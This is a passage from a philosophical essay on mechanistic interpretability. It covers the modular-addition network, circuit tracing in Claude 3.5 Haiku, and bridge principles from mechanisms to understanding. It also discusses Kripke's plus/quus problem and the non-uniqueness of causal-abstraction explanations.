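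cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

If c is 13, a + b − c is 126 − 13 = 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible. If c is 14, a + b − c is 112, one step short of a full turn when k = 1, and the score is cos(3.19°), or 0.9985. The score for 12 is the same. The right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than these two, and a small inaccuracy in the multiplications could easily reverse the ranking.

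Higher frequencies separate the neighbours. With k = 52, moving from 13 to 14 is a turn of 165.7 degrees, almost to the opposite side of the circle, so 14 scores −0.969. But every frequency has near ties somewhere. With k = 14, eight steps cover 14 × 8 = 112 of the circle's 113 parts, so 21 and 5, which are eight steps from 13, both score 0.998.

The network deals with this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that it relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how four possible answers to 55 + 71 score at each frequency, assuming all five count equally.

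| Frequency k | Answer 13 | Answer 14 | Answer 21 | Answer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

A wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on one frequency, but it then scores much lower on at least one of the others. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 29 and 110, get 2.59 each, so the right answer now leads by 2.41 instead of 0.0015.

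The researchers had evidence that the network used this method, beyond the fact that the method would work. They found the cosines and sines in the network's weights, and its answers got worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies but not when they removed the others. Sharkey and colleagues say that people might do such sums with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

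Later work has shown that networks trained on this task don't always learn this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) slightly changed the design of similar networks and found that some of them reached equally good answers another way. These networks still put the numbers on circles, but they start from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding the angles.

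There is also evidence that larger models add in a similar way to the small network. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three general-purpose language models with 6 to 8 billion weights each. In all three, the activations for whole numbers lie roughly along a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while moving forward. Position around the circles represents properties such as a number's last digit, and distance forward represents its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating along this curve, but the fit is less exact than in the small network, which had nothing else to learn.

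### Circuits in a deployed model

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes the results. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the model's layers compute, instead of only copying their activations. They could then follow how one feature influenced another through the layers and diagram how the model reached a particular answer.

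In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The researchers then replaced the features for Texas with features for California taken from a different prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only stored the pair "Dallas, Austin", the replacement should not have changed the answer in this way. But the diagram also shows a route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both the intermediate step and a stored association.

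In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The model produces one word at a time, but in this case features for the last word influenced the words before it.

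A later study of the same model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025), also found circles and curves. It examined how the model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The activations for this count lie along a curve, and some attention heads in effect rotate that curve to compare the count with the line width. An autoencoder splits the curve into many features, one for each range of counts. This list of features is accurate, but it hides the simpler fact that they are all parts of one curve.

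These results come from much larger models than Othello-GPT or the adding network, but they cover much less of what the models do. Each diagram describes one prompt, and the experimenters have to test separately whether the same circuit operates on other prompts. The diagram also describes the imitation of the model, so they have to intervene on the real model to confirm that it works the same way. Lindsey's team say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

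## What has to be assumed to get from a mechanism to a verdict of understanding?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained how their network adds, and Lindsey's team traced Claude's steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Neither group had to decide whether its model understands addition or geography. Such a verdict requires a bridge principle that links mechanisms to understanding, and Beckmann and Queloz work one out in detail. They argue that the findings make it increasingly hard to believe that language models merely match surface patterns, but only when the findings are combined with a theory of understanding.

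### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz hold that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by the connections involved.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. The phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", the Russian name of the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it in fog all concern the same bridge. The corresponding mechanism is a feature, such as the one for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It has to respond to all these forms, be most active for the bridge itself, and affect what the model writes. It must also be possible for the feature to be wrong, since anyone who has a concept can misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz borrow an argument that training selects features for what they do, and so gives this one the function of tracking the bridge. Strong activity in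 response to something unrelated to the bridge then counts as an error.

State-of-the-world understanding connects different things in the way they happen to be connected in fact. For facts that don't change, the mechanism lies in the network's weights. In the simplest case, one large weight would lead from a unit for the bridge to a unit for San Francisco. Features usually spread over many units, so a whole layer of weights does the job, turning the direction for the bridge into a mixture such as

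0.9 × (in San Francisco) + 1.0 × (completed in 1937) + 0.8 × (designed by Joseph Strauss).

Their example for facts that change is Othello-GPT's record of the board. They consider a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. A scientist could find the jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if no variable stands for them, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

Beckmann and Queloz reply that a simple linear probe can read the board from the network, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that the network relies on this record of the board when it predicts moves. The point about neighbouring squares is the weakest. They found this grid of directions by repeating an analysis from Li's team, but they didn't check whether the network uses it, and Li's team had seen a fainter version with probes trained on random projections of the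 moves. The network's reliance on the record is better evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because altering the winds that make up a jet stream in a climate model would also change the model's forecast.

Principled understanding connects many facts by a rule that covers them all. Its mechanism is a circuit, and the main example is the small adding network. The circuit that continues ABABA by looking back for an earlier A works for any sequence, but Beckmann and Queloz say it falls short of principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

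### Finding, bridge principle and verdict

Their argument about the adding network comes to this:

1. Finding: the network stopped relying on memorised answers and now adds numbers with a compact circuit that works by rotation.
2. Bridge principle: to understand a subject is to grasp the connections within it, especially the principles that unify its facts.
3. Verdict: the network has a principled understanding of addition modulo 113.

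The bridge principle comes from philosophers such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm, who developed it mainly with humans in mind. No experiment on the network supports it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore don't expect anyone to learn what understanding is from the circle, which concedes much of the conceptual-versus-causal objection.

The verdict still doesn't follow, because the finding is about what a circuit does, while the bridge principle is about what someone grasps. The argument needs the further premise that a system grasps a connection by containing and using a circuit that embodies it. Beckmann and Queloz sometimes avoid this premise by weakening the verdict, saying that a model has "a functional analogue" of conceptual understanding, or an organisation that supports "understanding-like unification". But something can be like understanding without being understanding. Elsewhere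 they say that some models' internal organisation warrants the word "understanding" in a "non-metaphorical" sense, and that claim does need the premise.

### What Wittgenstein said about seeing connections

Beckmann and Queloz cite §122 of the *Investigations* for the idea that understanding is "seeing connections". There, Wittgenstein is explaining why philosophers get confused. He says that a main source of our failure to understand is that we lack a clear overview of how we use our words. A "perspicuous representation" sets out those uses so that we can take them in together, and produces "just that understanding which consists in 'seeing connexions'". He adds that this is why finding and inventing intermediate cases is important. His drugged reader, who feels that he is reciting from memory, is one such case.

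In §122, Wittgenstein is describing a kind of understanding that competent speakers often lack. A woman can read the newspaper aloud and tell when her son is only pretending to read, yet not know how to answer when a philosopher asks her what reading is. She understands the word "read" without having the overview Wittgenstein describes. So §122 can't be an account of what it is to understand a word, let alone of understanding in general.

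Later, in §§531–532, Wittgenstein distinguishes understanding a sentence that we could replace with another from understanding one, as in a poem, where no other words would do. He says both uses belong to his concept of understanding, and he doesn't look for something they share. When he discusses the pupil and the number series, he compares understanding to an ability.

Without §122, Beckmann and Queloz have less support for the principle, but they can still make their argument because the other philosophers they cite do defend it. The principle is also plausible for understanding a subject. A boy who carries tens flawlessly but has no idea why the method works has missed the connection between carrying and the value of each column.

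The principle that understanding consists in making connections is less plausible for understanding a request to pass the butter. The listener arguably connects the word "butter" with butter, but if that is enough, Block's enormous table would also understand, because it connects every question with a sensible reply. Excluding the table requires a criterion for which connections count, and Beckmann and Queloz mostly rely on unification, in which a few principles cover a great many cases.

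### Does the circuit give the network a grasp of addition?

Suppose someone marks 113 equal steps around a cardboard disc and fits a motor that turns it. When they type in 55 and 71, the motor turns the disc 55 steps and then 71 more, and a pointer shows 13. The disc stores no sums, and the same method gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of inputs. The disc embodies the same connection as the network's circuit, and that connection explains its answers. If that is enough to grasp modular addition, then the disc grasps modular addition.

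Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its method, whereas somebody designed the disc. But an engineer who understood the method could choose suitable weights and type them into an untrained network, which would then add in the same way as the trained one. If only the trained network understands, then understanding depends partly on a system's history, and finding the circuit isn't enough to verify that the system understands.

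A better reply is that grasping a connection takes more abilities than the disc has. In *Understanding Why* (2015), the philosopher Alison Hills says that someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions in similar cases. Beckmann and Queloz cite Hills and regard the network's success with new sums as a sign of such abilities. But the disc can do new sums too, and neither it nor the network could work out the answer on a clock with 112 hours, because the number 113 is built into both. A pupil who had grasped the principle could do it quickly. The network is closer to understanding than one that memorised a list of sums, but it is still far from meeting Hills's standard.

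It is also hard to say how many principles the network uses. Beckmann and Queloz describe a compact circuit when they argue that the network has principled understanding. Later, to show that models use several mechanisms at once, they cite the same network's five frequencies as five separate calculations. Both descriptions are accurate. Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have one correct division into parts, and that different divisions may suit different research aims. If they are right, how unified the network's method is may depend partly on the research aim.

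In larger models, a circuit that works correctly doesn't always determine the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for processing the logical form of syllogisms correctly. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are believable, can override it. The model readily accepts that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept an argument that counts as equally valid but begins "All apples are vegetations". It would be odd to say that this model grasps the principle because one of its parts would have given the right answer. So the premise that a model with the right circuit grasps the principle must also require that the circuit normally determines what the model does.

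### Rules that a model has to discover for itself

The adding network's circuit does not change after training. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, in which a system works out a new principle while it is in use. To judge whether language models have fluid understanding, they turn to the ARC-AGI tests. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz say that people find these tasks intuitive and that models typically have more difficulty with them.

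The best models no longer do. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5 per cent on the original puzzles with a great deal of computing power. In March 2026 the foundation released a harder version, in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar environments and discover how they work. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.5 per cent or less at release, while people could solve every environment. By September 2026 the best models were doing far better on that version too.

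Since Beckmann and Queloz treat poor results on these tests as evidence of limited fluid understanding, they should count good results as evidence for it. But unlike the circle, good results show that a model found the rules without revealing a circuit that it put together while doing so. Beckmann and Queloz therefore rely on mechanisms for crystallised understanding and on performance for fluid understanding. This is consistent if understanding is an ability, but anyone who identifies understanding with a mechanism also has to assume that such performance makes the mechanism likely.

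### Two programs for falling objects

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, try to make such assumptions explicit. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements and gets 83 per cent of the questions on a test right. EQUATION uses the formula

d = ½ × g × t²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76 per cent right. One scientist says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it did better on the test. Another prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. They agree on all the facts about both programs.

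On what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal properties, and tests give only indirect evidence of them. On an ability-based account, it means performing well, perhaps across a wide range of cases. Either account can favour EQUATION, which can handle times that aren't in the table. But on an ability-based account the formula only explains why the program understands, whereas on a model-based account having the formula is at least part of its understanding.

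Some accounts also require a certain history or experience. An AI therapist might have learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. If a second Alex would have left it in the same state, its internal properties don't explain why we say it understands the first Alex and not the second. Accounts that require experience hold that nobody fully understands grief without having felt something like it.

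The word "indicators" in Beckmann and Queloz's title suggests that mechanisms are evidence of understanding, but by their three definitions, a model understands when it has certain mechanisms. The syllogisms exposed a weakness in such views that Chen and colleagues also describe. If a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but he often misapplied it, we might be reluctant to say that he understood the law.

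Chen and colleagues accept the main point of the conceptual-versus-causal objection when they say that any inference from evidence to understanding requires an account of what understanding is. They don't choose an account, but they suggest that ability-based accounts may suit AI systems that people use as tools, and that history and experience may matter more for systems that act as companions or therapists. This is sensible advice for researchers planning a test, but it is less helpful to a patient who asks whether her AI therapist understands her, because she isn't asking which account would be most useful to its developers.

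### What an inner state is about

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to find out what a system believes and wants, not only which concepts are active in it. The bridge feature could be active when a model judges that the bridge is in San Francisco, denies that it is in Los Angeles, or wonders how long it is. Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running record of such attitudes.

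To keep this log, researchers would need a theory of what gives an inner state its content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Suppose a direction in a network's activations is active for cats and for foxes at dusk. If a state represents whatever activates it, this one represents both cats and foxes at dusk, and it is never wrong. If a state represents what training selected it to track, this one may represent only cats, and it is wrong whenever a fox activates it. Two researchers who hold different theories could therefore agree about every experiment on the network and still make different entries in the log.

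Chalmers therefore needs a bridge principle too, but his is about belief and other attitudes. He looks for it partly in philosophical theories of how mental states get their content, so he doesn't claim that a mechanism alone determines how it should be interpreted. Even a complete log of these attitudes wouldn't settle whether the system understands, since a student may believe every line of a proof because she trusts her lecturer, without knowing why the last line follows from the others.

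### Meaning and intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. They conclude that what these models write has no meaning. This doesn't directly address whether models understand, but if the argument is right, a model can't show that it understands something by explaining it.

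Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with examples. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If so, what "bat" means here depends on her intention and not just on how her listeners take it.

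The intention can be unconscious, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything like this happens in a language model. They say that the model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same way for the animal and the equipment, that it is trained only to predict tokens, and that it selects its words partly at random.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat" is true of the numbers that enter the network, but later layers add information from the surrounding words. Beckmann and Queloz explain how a model can process "bank" differently when "water", "mud" and "fish" occur nearby. If a feature for flying mammals leads a model to write "bat", it is hard to see why that feature couldn't be an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard. They can reply that a list of numbers could stand for infinitely many things,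 but the same is true of a pattern of nerve signals.

They also contrast a model with Sita, who is asked the way to New York University. She remembers which train goes there and says so, whereas they think a model stores only which tokens tend to occur together. The step through Texas suggests that a model sometimes draws on more than that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye follow the order of inquiry that Bennett and Hacker recommend. They first decide what meaning requires by asking what we would say about Sita, then use facts about models to argue against the claim that the models' sentences have meaning. The second step is about how models work, so interpretability researchers could show that it is wrong without disputing the first.

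### Starting with what the model does

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it is a mistake to start with a model's low-level workings. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they reject arguments that a model can't understand because it is just a program for predicting text, since one could also dismiss people as just cells exchanging ions. They start with what users observe, such as a chatbot answering a question or making a suggestion. They argue that something that answers questions knows things, and that something that knows things has beliefs. From these links and others like them, they conclude that sophisticated language models understand, believe and intend, though they leave consciousness aside.

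Their bridge principles lead from behaviour to understanding, so they can accept that a circuit doesn't define understanding and that we can verify understanding without finding one. On this point they are closer to Bennett and Hacker than Beckmann and Queloz are, although their verdict about computers is the opposite of Bennett and Hacker's.

Cappelen and Dever's argument is weakest where it starts, with the observation that chatbots answer questions. Ben-Yami denied that Block's machine answers questions at all, because it only recites other people's answers. If he is right, someone who discovers that a chatbot works like Block's machine has to withdraw her claim that it answered her. Cappelen and Dever could insist that even Block's machine answers questions, but few people would accept that. Otherwise they have to assume that chatbots work differently, which is an assumption about mechanisms.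 Interpretability researchers have found some good evidence for it.

### Understanding in one setting and another

Stokhof doubts that there is a yes-or-no answer to whether language models understand. He regards understanding as an ability to act appropriately, tied to practices such as teaching, engineering or conversation, and its standards vary with the practice. A schoolgirl may understand calculus well for her age but not well enough to plot the course of a spacecraft. Neither standard is the real one. He calls understanding a travelling concept because it changes a little as people carry it from one setting to another.

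Understanding also depends on related abilities. Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed. It responds to the time but can't tell when a reminder is out of place, so he says it doesn't understand. Representations may be involved when a person understands such a situation, but Stokhof denies that understanding it consists in having them.

Of all these writers, Stokhof agrees most with the claim that mechanisms can't define understanding. But he rejects the view that philosophers must settle the concept before scientists begin, and he thinks people may change the concept as they get used to living with AI systems.

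Stokhof shows that the question of whether a system understands is incomplete until we know which standard the person asking has in mind. His reasons don't show that it has no yes-or-no answer once the standard is known. A boy who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for a five-year-old and short for a man, and neither statement is vague. Similarly, if someone asks whether a model understands calculus well enough to mark school homework, the answer may well be yes or no.

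He also relies on claims about mechanisms more than one would expect. He says that the core of a generative AI system consists of statistical patterns between words, and that a system trained on grammatical nonsense would be structurally and functionally the same as one trained on real texts. The second claim is hard to believe, since training on nonsense wouldn't lead a network to develop "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". Even if both claims were true, they would describe a system's internal workings, which on his view don't supply the criterion for understanding.

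Mechanistic findings could still be evidence about a system's abilities. A tax office that wants a model to answer letters from the public may not care whether it understands tax law by a philosopher's standard. But the office can't test the model on every letter in advance, so it has good reason to ask which rule the model is following.

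## Can experiments on a network show which rule it follows?

The tax office would need to know how a model would answer letters it hasn't seen, and which of its answers are mistakes, to say which rule the model follows when it answers letters. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that no fact about a person settles which rule she is following, even a rule as simple as addition. His argument seems to be a problem for interpretability research too, since the facts he considers include how a machine works.

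### Plus and quus

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

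Suppose someone adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, one that matches addition on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one. If so, she should have said 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what makes it true that she meant addition.

She may reply that she learned a method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the total. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting the combined heap gives the same answer as counting it, unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The same difficulty arises with Wittgenstein's pupil, who can apply the formula he has learned in more than one way.

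She may also say that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. Her dispositions also include her mistakes, so if she tends to forget to carry, the function that matches them exactly isn't addition. We can call those answers mistakes only if we already take her to mean plus.

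Suppose a designer builds an adding machine and says that she meant whatever function it computes. The machine will wear out after finitely many sums, and it can break down before that. If a gear slips and the machine prints 5 for 68 + 57, we call this a malfunction because she meant it to add. If she had meant it to compute quus, for which 5 is the correct result, the slipping gear would have given the right answer by luck. So we need to know the rule before we can tell which movements are breakdowns. Wittgenstein remarks in §193 of the *Investigations* that when we treat a machine as a symbol of how it moves, we forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt.

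### History, simplicity and practice

The philosopher Ruth Millikan replied in 1990 that natural selection can determine what counts as a mistake. Male hoverflies chase passing females, and the angle at which a male turns depends on how fast the female's image moves across his eye. One can invent a rival rule that matches this one in every case hoverflies have met but differs in some other case. Millikan says the male's nervous system doesn't have the function of following the rival rule, because the case where it differs does nothing to explain how his ancestors caught females. A wrong turn is a mistake because it departs from the rule that does explain how they caught them.

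This reply lets us distinguish what the fly does from what it is supposed to do, which an appeal to dispositions could not do. But it works only if a good explanation leaves out exceptions that explain nothing, so it already relies on a preference for simplicity.

One could say that the woman means plus because plus is the simplest rule that fits what she does. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. A defender might reply that the fact is simply that plus is the simplest rule that fits, but then he has to say what makes a rule simple. People who grew up with a word for quus could define plus as "quus, except that when either number is 57 or more you don't say 5 but carry on as before", and plus would seem more complicated to them.

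Kripke's solution is that other people's practice determines what is correct. They call a person's answer right if it agrees with theirs, and they correct her if it doesn't. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected that this isn't Wittgenstein's view, since he says in §201 that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's performance. Barman and colleagues likewise say a speaker is accountable to a continuing practice, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of the test, but people also correct chatbots in conversation, and developers use such corrections in training. If practice determines which rule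 is being followed, it is not obvious that language models are excluded from that practice.

### All 12,769 sums

The network that adds modulo 113 should be the easiest case for answering the sceptic by experiment. It can take only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a computer can try them all, so the sceptic can't appeal to sums that nobody has tried. A version of quus for this network would give 5 whenever either number was 57 or more, and it would disagree with addition modulo 113 on 9,413 of the pairs. If the network gives 12 for 68 + 57, the correct sum modulo 113, it isn't computing quus.

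He can still appeal to numbers above 112, but the network cannot take them as input. His doubt does not affect our claim if we say only that the network adds the numbers from 0 to 112.

It matters more for language models, which can take numbers of almost any length as input. Barman and colleagues found that several models added almost perfectly up to the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often changed the length at which this happened, but did not prevent it. Barman and colleagues say that the plus and quus problem predicts this.

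The collapse shows that these models don't compute addition at every length, but the sceptic would ask the same question about a model that never collapsed. A collapse also doesn't show that a model follows some other rule, since a schoolgirl who gets lost in a forty-digit sum may still mean plus. Barman and colleagues would expect memory limits like hers to cause a gradual decline, so they regard a sudden decline as evidence that the model never acquired the rule. This is reasonable evidence about how the model works, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question.

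For the small network, it remains unclear what counts as an error. Suppose the output weights for 13 and 14 are swapped, so that the network outputs 14 for 6 + 7 and 13 for 6 + 8. We could say that it gets 226 of the 12,769 sums wrong, or that it gets none wrong and follows a different rule, which is addition modulo 113 with 13 and 14 swapped. Researchers could trace the odd answers to the last step, show that everything before it works as it did, and tell an engineer exactly what to change. But they call the swap a fault because they know that someone trained the network to add.

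Suppose that another team wanted the exchanged answers, perhaps for a simple code, and trained a second network whose weights ended up exactly the same as the damaged one's. The second network's answer of 14 for 6 + 7 is correct, while the same answer from the damaged network is a mistake. No experiment on the two networks could reveal this difference, because they are identical inside. Both Millikan and Kripke would place it outside the networks. Millikan would say that the networks have different functions because they have different training histories, and Kripke would point to what the two teams accept as right.

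The other doubt is whether the network adds numbers at all, or only rotates points around a circle. Its inputs are 113 symbols, and researchers decided which symbol stands for which number. Given the symbols for 55 and 71, the network outputs the symbol for 13, which is the correct sum modulo 113. Suppose we instead read each symbol as twice its usual number, modulo 113. The same three symbols then stand for 110, 29 and 26, and the answer is still correct because 110 + 29 = 139 = 113 + 26. Multiplying by any whole number from 2 to 112 works too, so 111 unusual readings fit every answer.

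We can even read the network as multiplying, if we take the symbol for n to stand for the remainder when 4ⁿ is divided by 227. The symbols for 1, 2, 3 and 4 then stand for 4, 16, 64 and 29. On this reading, the network's output of 4 for the inputs 2 and 2 means that 16 × 16 leaves a remainder of 29, which is also true. The reading works for every pair of inputs, because multiplying powers of 4 adds their exponents, and 4¹¹³ leaves a remainder of 1.

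So the circuit alone does not make the network an adder of numbers. A shopkeeper adds by moving beads on an abacus, given that he uses the beads as numbers. Similarly, the network adds by rotating points, given that the researchers use its symbols as numerals. What a child's numerals mean also depends on what she does with them. If she took "seven" to mean fourteen, we would find out when she laid the table for seven people.

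### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

People who agree on what function a network computes may still disagree about how the network computes it. Many researchers test claims about how a network computes its function using a method called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to say what it means for a network or a brain to implement an algorithm.

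The researchers start with a candidate algorithm, written as a set of variables that depend on each other. They then map each variable to particular activations in the network. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and let it finish. If the map is right, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's would if they made the corresponding change to its variable.

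Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both show matching pictures or both show different ones. Leaving aside the inputs, a natural algorithm has three variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the first two pictures match, and 0 if they don't.
- B₂ is the same for the other two pictures.
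- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 if they aren't.

A very small network can do this task. In a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues describe, each picture is an input x that is 0 or 1, and the network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

with h₃ and h₄ calculated in the same way from x₃ and x₄. Its output is y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|. The map says that B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, that B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and that C is 1 when y = 0.

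| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, with h₁ and h₂ from the second run | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third run, the first two pictures match, but the network behaves as though they were different. The algorithm predicts the new answer, because changing B₁ from 1 to 0 makes it equal to B₂.

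The formal condition requires this to work for every intervention i that the map covers:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system (the network) and H is the high-level algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

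In a trained network, usually no group of units corresponds neatly to B₁. Researchers therefore redescribe the activations before they look for the variables, often by rotating the activation space. Geiger and other colleagues found the algorithm in a network trained on the picture task only after such a rotation.

The test also has to deal with mistakes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the exact condition is all or nothing, so the network with 13 and 14 exchanged fails to implement addition modulo 113 but perfectly implements the rule with the exchange. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest two reasons for still preferring the simpler algorithm. A larger system may treat the unusual answers as errors and tend to correct them, or simpler algorithms may give better predictions in general.

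### Thousands of explanations for one network

If only one algorithm passed the test for each network, the researchers could at least say which method the network used. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one did, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

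They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. Then they tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 maps that passed the swapping test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

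Widening the network's hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

This is a serious problem for anyone who finds one circuit that passes the tests and concludes that it is the mechanism. But the network computes XOR under all these explanations. They differ in how it does so, or in where in the network each step happens. The results therefore don't make it any harder to say which function this network computes, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts which function a person means.

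Some of the circuits may also fail a stricter test, because a part that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed may contribute little when the network is intact. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether a circuit should be rejected just because it has one more unit than another.

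They also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer may not care which explanation of a network she has if it lets her predict and control the network. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know whether the network grasps a principle, because we can't use a bridge principle about circuits to decide that until we know which circuit to apply it to.

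### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

The second result, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, is that under fairly mild assumptions, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task if researchers may use any map they like. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, that some setting of each layer would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

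An unrestricted map can pair each combination of the algorithm's variables with some activations that happen to produce the required output, even if those activations are unrelated to one another. The swapping test then succeeds because of this pairing, even if the network uses nothing like the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested finds the order of the two names and uses it to choose one. When they used a neural network as a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100 per cent of the tests, although those models had learned nothing. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

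But the flexible maps no longer produced a match when the test used different names from those used to fit them. A correct account of how a model tracks two people in a sentence should work whatever their names are.

### Rocks and walls

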